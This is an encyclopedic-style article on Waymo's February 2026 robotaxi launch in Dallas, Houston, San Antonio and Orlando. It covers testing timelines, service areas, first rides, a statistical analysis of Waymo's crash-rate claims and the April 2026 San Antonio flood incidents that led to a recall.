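| Orlando | March or May 2025 | 18 November 2025 | By 12 December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 9 to 11 months | At least 74 days |
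| Miami | 2025 | 5 December 2024 | 18 November 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Under 13 months | 65 days |

Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo planned to begin testing in Miami the following year. Waymo had already tested in the city's rain some years before. *Waymo expands fully autonomous offering to Miami* (Leggett, 2026) describes the first public rides there.

Sources also differ on when testing began in Dallas. The Dallas Observer's *Who's Driving That?* says people began noticing the cars in November, but Axios had listed Dallas among Waymo's test cities in May.

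Waymo took much longer in Austin, where it announced testing in March 2023 and carried its first public riders two years later, in March 2025. Axios dates the start of testing to March 2024, which would make the gap one year, though that date may refer to a later stage. Either way, the Texas cities that opened in 2026 took less time than Austin, except perhaps Dallas, whose exact starting date is uncertain.

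Electrek treats this speed as an answer to Tesla's supporters, who had argued that Waymo could never grow quickly because it needs detailed maps. Electrek seems to be right about the maps, since Waymo mapped and tested in several large cities at once in well under a year. The dates are weaker evidence about cost, where Electrek concedes that Tesla has a big advantage, and about how well the cars drove in those cities.

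The December dates are close together, which suggests that Waymo approved one software release for all four cities and then introduced it in stages. Waymo has not confirmed this, but it would fit the review process that Favarò and colleagues describe.

In Dallas, employees rode around downtown and near Love Field airport, according to Axios' *Waymo's driverless cars to hit Dallas roads soon* (2025). Jasper Kenzo Sundeen of the San Antonio Report wrote that testing in San Antonio would start downtown and in surrounding areas, including the airport.

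### Depots and fleet partners

Avis Budget Group, the car rental company, handles parking, charging and cleaning for Waymo's robotaxis in Dallas under a multiyear partnership. Waymo's *Introducing our next city* (2025) lists Avis's duties as infrastructure, maintenance, general depot operations and getting vehicles ready for the road. Waymo remains responsible for testing the Waymo Driver and for its performance, according to Avis's statement in Automotive World. Riders book through Waymo's own app.

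The deal makes sense for both companies because Avis already knows how to look after large numbers of cars, and Waymo can add cities without building a maintenance business in each one. Avis described the partnership as part of its change from renting cars to managing other companies' fleets, and both companies said they hoped to extend it to more cities.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) describes a $3.8 million renovation of a 60,000-square-foot depot site at 1208 Viceroy Drive in Dallas. The plans include vehicle lifts, ramps, guard booths and Level 2 chargers, which usually take several hours to fill a battery. Avis and Waymo scheduled the work from 2 February to 2 July 2026. If they kept to that schedule, the renovation was only three weeks along on launch day, so they presumably kept at least some of the first cars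 elsewhere.

Waymo named no fleet partner for Houston, San Antonio or Orlando when it announced its plans in November or when it launched service there in February. It has used partners elsewhere, including Moove, which took over maintenance of its cars in Phoenix.

### Police, fire crews and local groups

Police and firefighters need to know how to approach a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and how to move it if it blocks them. Waymo wrote its first guide for them in 2018. Waymo (2024) reports that it had trained more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies across the country by December 2024. That was before the road trips to the four cities, so the total doesn't show how many crews there had training by launch day.

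Waymo's staff hold hands-on sessions with local police, fire and ambulance services "well in advance" of opening to the public, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). In January 2026, GHSA and Waymo added a free online course, also meant for tow-truck operators, according to Shift into Safe News' *GHSA, Waymo unveil new online safety training for first responders*. The course can reach people on every shift but cannot replace practice with an actual car. Texas was not yet enforcing its requirement for an emergency plan, so crews there depended largely on what Waymo chose to offer.

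The company also worked with local organizations, including Downtown Dallas Inc., Bike Houston, Vibrant Works in San Antonio and Lighthouse Central Florida, which serves people with sight loss. Robotaxis matter to blind people, who can use them alone, and to cyclists, who have to share the road with them.

In Dallas, Waymo parked a car outside city hall for council members to look at but not ride in. FOX 4's *Waymo demonstrates self-driving ride-share ahead of 2026 Dallas launch* found two of them optimistic. One, Chad West, accepted that the cars carried risks but said human drivers also have bad days and miss things.

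### Incidents and public reaction

Most of the problems that local reporters described during the testing had happened in Austin. FOX 4 in Dallas reported a list of complaints from the City of Austin, including cars stalling and speeding. Emergency crews there had reported a collision and said that Waymos had driven past security checkpoints and blocked police checkpoints. An Austin resident complained that the cars brake as soon as a light turns yellow, which surprises drivers behind them.

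Axios counted at least 16 collisions involving Waymo's cars in Austin between 16 June and 15 September 2025, when the company had over 100 cars there. The federal records do not show who was at fault. The count also means little without the number of miles driven, because a taxi that drives a lot will sometimes be hit by other drivers.

Waymo also had software problems. In May 2025, the month it announced the road trips to Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, it recalled more than 1,200 cars with its fifth-generation system after some had hit gates and chains. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo had updated the software before it filed the recall. In December, as Waymo was removing the safety drivers from its cars, it faced reports that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

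An earlier robotaxi company, General Motors' Cruise, had also run cars in Houston and Dallas. During Cruise's short time in Houston, its driverless cars were involved in at least three collisions and briefly jammed traffic in the Montrose neighborhood. Cruise began testing in Dallas in October 2023, stopped a month later after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and started again in July 2024. GM closed the business that December.

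Officials and business groups mostly welcomed Waymo. Orlando's mayor, Buddy Dyer, promised to be one of the first riders. Trish DeBerry, who runs the downtown group Centro San Antonio, said it would help residents get comfortable with the cars. Some of the friendliest statements appeared in Waymo's own announcements, so they are not a fair sample of local opinion. In Houston, Mayor Whitmire's office said only that he would continue to monitor the situation.

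CBS News found mixed views among Dallas residents in 2025. One driver thought it was normal to be a little scared of a new technology and expected the feeling to pass. In Houston, KPRC's *Waymo launches public self-driving rides in Houston* (2026) quoted a regular user of ride-hailing apps who found the idea of a car with no human there to stop it "a little scary" and was not sure about ever using one.

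## The launch on 24 February 2026

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Waymo invited some of the people who had downloaded its app in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to take their first rides. It said "tens of thousands" of people across the four cities had the app. Waymo promised to invite more riders on a rolling basis and to open the service to everyone later in the year. The cars had been driving around all four cities with nobody at the wheel since December, but people without an invitation still could not hail one.

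Waymo did not disclose the size of the first group. Its spokesperson Chris Bonelli declined to give a number for San Antonio, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo emailed invitations with a code to enter in the app. Another spokesperson, Mark Lewis, said the company wanted to avoid having "10,000 people competing for just two dozen vehicles", as Hermes reports in *Autonomous Vehicles Have Arrived in Orlando* (2026). Waymo's 3,000 cars were averaging about 19 rides a day each. At that rate, two dozen cars would need about three weeks to give 10,000 people one ride each.

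Each city seems to have started with a few dozen cars. KPRC reported "a couple dozen" in Houston. Bonelli told Axios that San Antonio had dozens and that Waymo planned to have hundreds there eventually.

### Cars, booking and fares

The cars were electric Jaguar I-PACE SUVs with the fifth-generation Waymo Driver, although the Dallas Observer listed the sixth generation's sensors.

A rider chooses a pickup point in the app and looks for a car with their initials on its spinning roof dome. The door handles extend when the rider unlocks the car by phone. The car has room for four passengers, including one in the front, and they can start the trip from the phone or a screen in the car. The screen also shows the route and the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that the software has detected.

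Riders can press a button to talk to a support agent, and sometimes the agent calls first. When a KPRC crew stayed in the car at the end of a ride to ask more questions, a support agent spoke over the speakers to check that everything was all right. Waymo said that the cameras inside the car do not record sound unless the rider allows it, and that it shares the video only if the law requires it, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

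The Orlando cars ran 24 hours a day, and Waymo estimated that a typical 15-minute trip cost about $10, according to WFTV's *Waymo driverless taxis launch in Orlando*. Waymo had also planned 24-hour service for Dallas. In San Antonio, Bonelli said only that fares would be "comparable" to those of Uber and Lyft.

Axios pointed out that Waymo has no drivers to pay bonuses to, which removes one cause of price swings. But WFTV reported that Waymo's fares still depend on demand as well as the length of the trip.

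Waymo rides are not necessarily cheaper than Uber or Lyft rides, even though passengers do not have to tip. Orlando Weekly cited a Business Insider comparison in San Francisco, in which Waymo rides without a tip cost at least as much as Uber rides with one. Lyft was the cheapest of the three, even with a tip.

### The first service areas

Waymo's announcement did not give the size of the service areas, but local reporters did. Their figures are consistent with the range of 25 to 60 square miles that Bloomberg Law reported. The table compares the local figures with each city's approximate land area from the US Census Bureau.

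| City | First service area (square miles) | City's land area (square miles) | Ratio | Places inside the service area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | About 60 | 500 | 12% | Downtown, the Pearl, Southtown, Alamo Heights |
| Orlando | Nearly 60 | 110 | 54% | Parramore, Florida Center, Universal Orlando |
| Dallas | 50 | 340 | 15% | Downtown, Oak Lawn, Bishop Arts, Highland Park |
| Houston | About 25 | 640 | 4% | Downtown, Midtown, Montrose, the Heights |

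Houston is by far the largest of the four cities but had the smallest service area. Lewis called the area the "right size for us to begin our offering", according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). The same article gives Waymo's Austin service area as 140 square miles. The four new areas together covered about 195 square miles.

The Houston cars stayed in the northwestern quadrant of the area inside the I-610 loop, the freeway that circles the center. The local blog Off the Kuff, in *Waymo arrives in Houston*, estimated from Waymo's map that the service covered about two-thirds of that quadrant. The service area also included River Oaks, Upper Kirby and Rice Military.

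In Dallas, the service area stretched from Northwest Highway in the north to Bishop Arts and parts of South Dallas in the south, according to Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas*. The city is nearly seven times as large as the service area, but the cars covered most of what a visitor would see, and the Dallas Observer thought they came "pretty close" to serving the entire city.

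The San Antonio service area stretched from North Star Mall down to the fairgrounds and the Frost Bank Center, the Spurs' arena. KSAT's *Waymo's driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026) also lists the River Walk, the Alamo and the convention center in the area.

Three of the service areas crossed city limits, so the ratios in the table overstate how much of each city they covered:

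- In Dallas, the area included Highland Park and University Park, according to Brown, in *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*. Both are separate municipalities surrounded by Dallas.
- Alamo Heights and Terrell Hills, which Cohen (2026), in *No driver?*, lists among the places served, are separate cities within San Antonio's outer boundary.
- The Orlando area ran from neighborhoods west of downtown south along Interstate 4 and Florida's Turnpike. By April it included Williamsburg, which is outside the city in Orange County, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026).

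Because of preemption, Waymo did not need permission from any of these smaller places either.

The Orlando service also left out part of downtown. Mac reported in *Driverless ride service Waymo is now available to everyone in Orlando* that the cars still did not go east of Interstate 4 there in April. Waymo did not serve City Hall until October.

### Freeways, airports and Walt Disney World

Waymo kept the cars off freeways in the new cities, although riders in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles could already take freeway trips. Lewis told WFTV that the company wanted to get the surface streets right first. The restriction matters more for trips across the service area than for short trips around downtown, particularly in Texas cities, where most long trips are by freeway.

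Waymo did not announce airport trips in any of the four cities. Bonelli said rides to San Antonio International Airport were not yet available. Houston's two main airports are well outside the I-610 loop. In *Waymo Is Live in Orlando*, the travel blogger joeheg (2026) attributed Orlando's lack of airport service to the ban on freeways. But Lewis said Waymo was working with the airport to gain access. Florida law lets airports decide where robotaxis may pick people up, so Waymo would have needed the airport's cooperation even if its cars had been using freeways.

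Sources disagree about whether Waymo's first Orlando service area included Walt Disney World. Ace (2026), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Arrive in Orlando*, wrote that Waymo's map included parts of the resort as well as the airport. Ace probably misread the map. At the launch, a company representative called both places "important expansion areas" for the future, according to Attractions Magazine's *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions* (2026), and they were still outside the service area in October. The blogger joeheg, citing Spectrum News 13, put the edge of the first service area just short of Disney World. Universal Orlando was inside the service area.

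These gaps made the Orlando service much more useful to residents than to tourists. A family staying on International Drive could ride to Universal if their hotel was inside the service area, but they needed other transport from the airport.

### The first rides

Mayor Dyer was the first official passenger in Orlando, on an eight-minute trip through downtown. He called the ride smooth, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando*. A local television station's traffic safety expert, known as Trooper Steve, also rode that day and found it "calm and reassuring", according to News 6's *'I feel safe'* (2026). He was impressed that the system detected a city bus coming through an intersection and a pedestrian in the crosswalk.

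In San Antonio, KSAT anchor RJ Marquez and photojournalist Adam Barraza rode from City Hall to the Alamo, past construction zones, pedestrians and large vehicles. Like several of the first-day rides, theirs was short and more or less a demonstration, with Waymo staff on hand to explain the car, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would get.

Axios' *What Waymo is like in Dallas* (2026) is more useful because its reporters took longer trips at busy times. On Thursday evening they rode from northeast Dallas to Victory Park, where the Mavericks were playing basketball. The car handled the traffic around the arena well and followed a traffic director's signals. On Sunday afternoon they rode from Greenville to Bishop Arts. A friend who joined them found it less stressful than an Uber or Lyft and forgot they were in a hurry.

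The car had more trouble finding a place to pull over on busy streets in both neighborhoods than it did driving. A human driver would often double-park for a few seconds or ask the passenger to walk to the corner. The reporters were also a little alarmed by how quickly the car moved off when a light turned green, because Dallas drivers know to wait for people running the red.

For waiting times, the best evidence from that week is from Miami, which had opened a month earlier with a service area of 60 square miles and, at first, no freeways for public riders. In the Miami Herald's *We're on our first driverless ride in Miami* (2026), two reporters describe a trip on 25 February from an office park near the airport to Brickell, a business district:

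| | Waymo | Uber estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 26 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Journey | 56 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Fare | $30.88 | Nearly $10 less |

The car stopped for about three minutes while trying to move into a left-turn lane, and drivers behind it honked. It later let the reporters out in traffic instead of at a drop-off zone. They took an Uber back, and its driver narrowly avoided a collision on the freeway and then ran up onto a curb.

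One trip is not enough to estimate an average wait, and this one was unusually unfavorable to Waymo because the quickest route was by freeway. Still, riders in the four new cities faced the same restriction on freeway travel and had few cars to share.

### Endorsements and doubts

Waymo published four local endorsements with its announcement. Dallas Mayor Eric Johnson said the service would strengthen the city's reputation for innovation. Orlando Mayor Dyer said the city had been working with Waymo for several months. Sallie Alcorn, a Houston council member who had ridden in Waymos on the West Coast, said she looked forward to having them for the World Baseball Classic and the soccer World Cup. Katie Ferrier of the Greater San Antonio Chamber of Commerce called Waymo's investment a sign of confidence in the city's workforce and infrastructure.

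The list did not include Houston's mayor or any elected official from San Antonio. The omissions may mean only that Waymo did not get their endorsements in time, but they make support from city governments look a little less uniform than the announcement suggested.

Dyer also defended the cars' safety, saying that human drivers have far more accidents than self-driving cars. In its announcement, Waymo compared injury crashes per mile, which is a more useful comparison.

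Doubts that week concerned both safety and traffic. Christina Kalonji, a Houston resident who found the idea of riding without a driver a little scary, told KPRC that the cameras and spinning sensors also made her nervous. The station had recently filmed several Waymos backed up at a railroad crossing in northeast Houston. Waymo replied that its detailed maps let the cars reroute around blockages.

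KPRC's Bryce Newberry asked Lewis about sudden Texas storms. Lewis said that Waymo knew the state's weather from more than a year in Austin and that radar and lidar could often "see through the weather", but did not address flooded roads.

In San Antonio, an anonymous Reddit user worried about missing, faded and overlapping lane markings, especially around construction. Cohen, who quotes the comment from My San Antonio, adds that the region had many road projects under way. The worry is reasonable mainly where construction has moved the lanes since Waymo mapped them.

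The Houston Chronicle's editorial board accepted that self-driving cars were statistically safer than human drivers but expected them to be more annoying. Its main worry was "curb chaos", with robotaxis lining up outside stadiums, airports and concert venues. It wanted the city and county to mark out more pickup zones and encourage the owners of large private buildings to provide off-street space. Off the Kuff, which quotes the editorial, agreed and worried about the World Cup crowds. Axios' reporters had trouble with pulling over in Dallas, which suggests that the board was right to focus on curbs. Cities can also act on this problem, since they still control their curbs under Texas law.

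People also disagreed about the effect on public transit. Orlando Weekly reported criticism that robotaxis could undermine it, but noted that Waymo has offered incentives to use both robotaxis and transit. The Chronicle's board thought that buses and trains were still the best way to move large numbers of people, and that robotaxis could take riders to and from the stops. With a few dozen cars in each city, the service was too small to show whether it would do more to undermine transit or to support it.

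Houston and San Antonio had no city dashboard of incidents like Austin's. Axios pointed residents to the state transportation department's crash database, which includes reports on autonomous vehicles. But a crash database would not show how often a car blocked a lane without hitting anything.

On 13 March, the City of San Antonio published *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026), advising cyclists to signal their turns and drivers not to tailgate the cars. The city said other drivers might have to go around a Waymo that stopped because its sensors had detected something odd. It also told people not to touch a stopped Waymo, because it could suddenly start moving again.

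### Why four cities at once mattered

Counting Miami, Waymo had gone from five metropolitan areas to ten in less than five weeks. Opening in four cities in one day was the clearest sign yet that the company could run several launches in parallel. It had just raised $16 billion to pay for more. Liedtke reported that Waymo planned to expand to eight more American cities, including Las Vegas, Washington, Detroit and Boston, and that London was likely to be its first city overseas.

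The four cities were also part of Waymo's plan to give more than one million rides a week by the end of 2026. It was giving about 400,000 a week at the time, so the number of weekly rides had to grow by roughly 2% every week for the rest of the year.

At first, the new cities could contribute very little to the increase in weekly rides that Waymo needed. Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis, more than a third of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis now available in 10 cities* (2026). Each car averaged about 133 rides a week. At that rate, 30 cars in each new city would have added about 16,000 rides a week, raising Waymo's total by 4%. With 300 cars in each city, they would have added 160,000, about a quarter of the increase Waymo needed.

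Waymo's target of a million rides a week depended mostly on how quickly it could add cars in both new and existing cities. If rides per car stayed the same, it would need about 7,500 cars. Axios suggested that charging and maintenance could hold the company back, even though its cars were adapting quickly to new places.

Waymo's main American rivals, Tesla and the Amazon-owned Zoox, operated in far fewer places than Waymo's ten metropolitan areas. Liedtke wrote that both were still testing in only a few US cities. They already carried some members of the public, though, Tesla in Austin and Zoox in Las Vegas. Hermes reported that Tesla expected to start in Orlando and Tampa by June.

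Uber and Avride, a self-driving company based in Austin, had already begun a robotaxi service in Dallas in December 2025, covering downtown, Uptown, Turtle Creek and Deep Ellum. Brown called the service another driverless option, but Dallas Innovates noted that each car still had a safety driver. Uber was competing with Waymo in Dallas while supplying all of Waymo's riders in Austin and Atlanta. Lyft also planned to start a robotaxi service in Dallas as soon as 2026.

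## The safety record Waymo offered, and how far it applied to new cities

In its launch announcement, Waymo cited data from 127 million fully autonomous miles. It reported a ten-fold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, and a twelve-fold reduction in crashes injuring pedestrians, compared with human drivers. It said it was excited to bring these benefits to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, but none of the miles came from those cities. According to *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Shahan, 2025), the data came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin and ended in September 2025, two months before Waymo removed its first safety drivers in Dallas.

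### How Waymo calculates a reduction

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle defects and recalls. It counts the crashes with a particular outcome, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, and divides by its fully autonomous miles. A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo includes injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and crashes that were somebody else's fault.

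Waymo then needs a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. It takes police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and keeps only passenger vehicles. It then makes two adjustments:

- NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so every 68 injury crashes on record stand for about 100 real ones. Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly harder on Waymo.
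- Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its own cars drive most.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's records cover only its own cars' miles, so comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make a robotaxi look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

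The reduction is then:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human benchmark)

The newest figures on Waymo's safety page, which run through June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, which is 841 fewer.

A ten-fold reduction is 90%, and a twelve-fold reduction is about 92%. The full tables closest in time to the launch are on an earlier version of Waymo's page and cover 170.7 million miles through December 2025. They show five crashes injuring pedestrians, compared with 66 expected from the benchmark. For serious injuries, the published percentages imply three crashes, compared with 38 expected.

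Three is a small number, and luck could easily have made it one or six. Waymo accounts for this with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For three crashes, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Since 38 crashes were predicted, the true reduction could be anywhere from about four-fold to sixty-fold. The "ten-fold" figure in the launch announcement was based on even fewer miles, so it was good evidence that the reduction was large, but not of its exact size. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is a much more precise estimate because it is based on 182 crashes. The same calculation gives a range of about 79% to 85%, although this accounts only for chance and not for any error in the benchmark.

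### What Waymo and outside researchers found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, sets out the method. It covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse than humans on any crash type.

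The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' own descriptions of crashes involving automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This method removes trivial robotaxi crashes instead of adding an estimate of unreported human crashes, as Waymo's does.

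The researchers counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million fully autonomous Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

The results agree overall, but the benchmarks differ a lot. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's page uses 6.71. Their figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's is weighted towards the streets where its cars spend most time. Waymo still comes out about 76% better than humans in the IIHS data for San Francisco, so it does better than humans with either benchmark. But the percentage for a new city will depend a lot on which human drivers the benchmark includes.

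Rear-end collisions are the weakest part of Waymo's record. On its safety page, they account for 88 of the roughly 182 injury crashes, and the reduction compared with human drivers is only 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human-driven vehicles, but that difference could be due to chance. An Austin resident complained that Waymos brake abruptly at yellow lights, which may be part of the reason, but neither analysis tested this.

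### Do the results carry over to a new city?

Through December 2025, about 94% of the miles reported on Waymo's safety page came from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The rest came from Austin, with none from Florida.

Waymo's argument for moving to new cities is that it has built a "generalizable Driver" and a repeatable way of introducing it. The results by city give this some support:

| Area | Fully autonomous miles through June 2026 (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
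|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile is less than twice as high in its worst city as in its best, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the human benchmark.

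Atlanta is the most useful test because Waymo had made its safety claims before it had much data from there. Waymo (2025) left the city out of its September 2025 comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there. The company added Atlanta in June 2026, a year after opening there, according to Waymo (2026). The rates through June imply about seven injury crashes, compared with the 56 the benchmark predicted. Atlanta has also had no serious-injury crashes, but that means little so far because the benchmark predicted only about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a roughly 15% chance of causing none.

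The reductions have also stayed about the same as Waymo has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the 78 Waymo expected from human drivers, based on data from only Phoenix and San Francisco. The reduction is now 82%, based on five areas and six times the mileage.

Teoh and colleagues nevertheless warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to deploy. The warning is reasonable, but the record is still some evidence of how Waymo will perform in new cities. If the human benchmark in Dallas is like Austin's, Waymo's injury rate in Dallas would have to be nearly four times its rate in Los Angeles, its highest so far, to match that of human drivers. That seems unlikely for ordinary collisions. The risk is greater for hazards that were rare in the earlier cities, such as the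 flooded roads that led to the 2026 recall.

Insurers face the same problem when they price a policy for a new city. Actuaries often use a credibility-weighted average, which relies mostly on results from elsewhere at first and gives the city's own results more weight as they accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to driverless cars entering new areas, with Waymo's published mileage as its example. On launch day, an estimate for Houston or Orlando would have had to rely almost entirely on results from other cities.

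Waymo has still not published crash rates for Dallas, Houston, San Antonio or Orlando. The miles for the five areas in the table add up to the full 271.3 million, so the total leaves out the miles its cars drove in those four cities between December 2025 and June 2026.

### How many miles one city needs

Even a crash-free start in a new city proves little. If crashes happen at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of having none in *M* million miles is e^(−*rM*), which falls to 5% when *rM* is about 3. So after *M* million miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*M*. To show that its rate is below a human benchmark *b*, Waymo needs more than 3/*b* million crash-free miles.

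Austin's benchmarks are the closest available substitute for benchmarks from the new Texas cities. In its first safety update after the launch, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. With about 3,000 cars, that is roughly 1,300 miles per car. At that rate, a city with 30 cars would accumulate about 40,000 miles a week, and one with 300 cars about 400,000.

| Type of crash | Austin human benchmark (per million miles) | Crash-free miles needed | Time with 30 cars | Time with 300 cars |
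|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million | 23 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 million | 32 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.17 | 17.6 million | 8.5 years | 44 weeks |

These are minimum figures. Waymo uses two-sided intervals, which raise the 3 in the formula to about 3.7. A single injury crash would also raise the required mileage by more than half, and at Waymo's average rate, a city has only a slightly better than even chance of completing its first 0.9 million miles without one.

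The calculation also shows only that Waymo is better than the benchmark, a much weaker claim than a ten-fold reduction. For fatal crashes, the human rate in the IIHS study is about 0.022 per million miles, so one city would need about 136 million miles for the same calculation. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a separate fatality comparison, even for all its cities combined.

The Austin results are an example of how a small sample can mislead. Teoh and colleagues had only 555,000 miles from the city, with two reportable crashes. That gave Waymo a rate of 3.60 per million miles, about 3% higher than the human rate of 3.48, but two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13. Carscoops highlighted the Austin exception in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there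 would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies much of the data the public has to use to judge its safety. The company points out that crash reporting is compulsory, that NHTSA can act on inconsistent reports, and that anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. The mileage figures are harder to verify because no national rule requires companies to disclose them. Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, so their study is an independent check on the crashes but not on the mileage.

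*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data. Its results point in the same direction as those of Kusano and colleagues, but this method cannot show how often either group crashes. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month for each location. According to Carscoops, Teoh told IIHS's readers that without better data, the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

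Another dispute is about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a standard. Waymo answers that it wants to measure how its cars affect safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. An insurance study partly addresses the objection by comparing Waymo with recent human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment than older ones, though the comparison still includes drunk drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

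Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark allows for this by using human crashes from the same areas and leaving out freeways. However, even a fair comparison in Phoenix provides little evidence of how the cars would handle a Houston underpass in a storm. Waymo does not adjust directly for weather or time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. If Waymo suspends service in the worst storms while other people keep driving, the comparison will also slightly overstate Waymo's safety.

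Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the reduction in injuries but notes that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Since airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

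The objection that matters most to city officials is that some dangerous or disruptive behavior seldom injures anyone. Waymo replies that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly. But the injury rate does not rise when a Waymo delays a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Waymo's internal review covers improper stops, but Waymo has not published its targets for that review.

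## The San Antonio floods and the recall, April 2026 onwards

Two empty Waymos drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, about two weeks apart. Neither incident injured anyone, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate. But the second led Waymo to recall the software in all its driverless cars and stop carrying riders in San Antonio for almost five months.

### The two floods

The first car got stuck in high water on 4 April at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive and had to be pulled out, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo had been carrying the public in San Antonio for less than six weeks. It had added San Antonio International Airport, its first airport in Texas, to its service on 31 March, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a republished San Antonio Express-News story.

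The second flood came on Monday 20 April. The airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, its third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, both tagged "considerable", the middle of the National Weather Service's three threat levels. Northeast of the airport, rescuers got at least one person out of fast-moving water.

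That night an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which Waymo reported the defect. The flood then swept the car into Salado Creek. The radio station WMMO (2026) reported that Waymo did not disclose where the car left the road.

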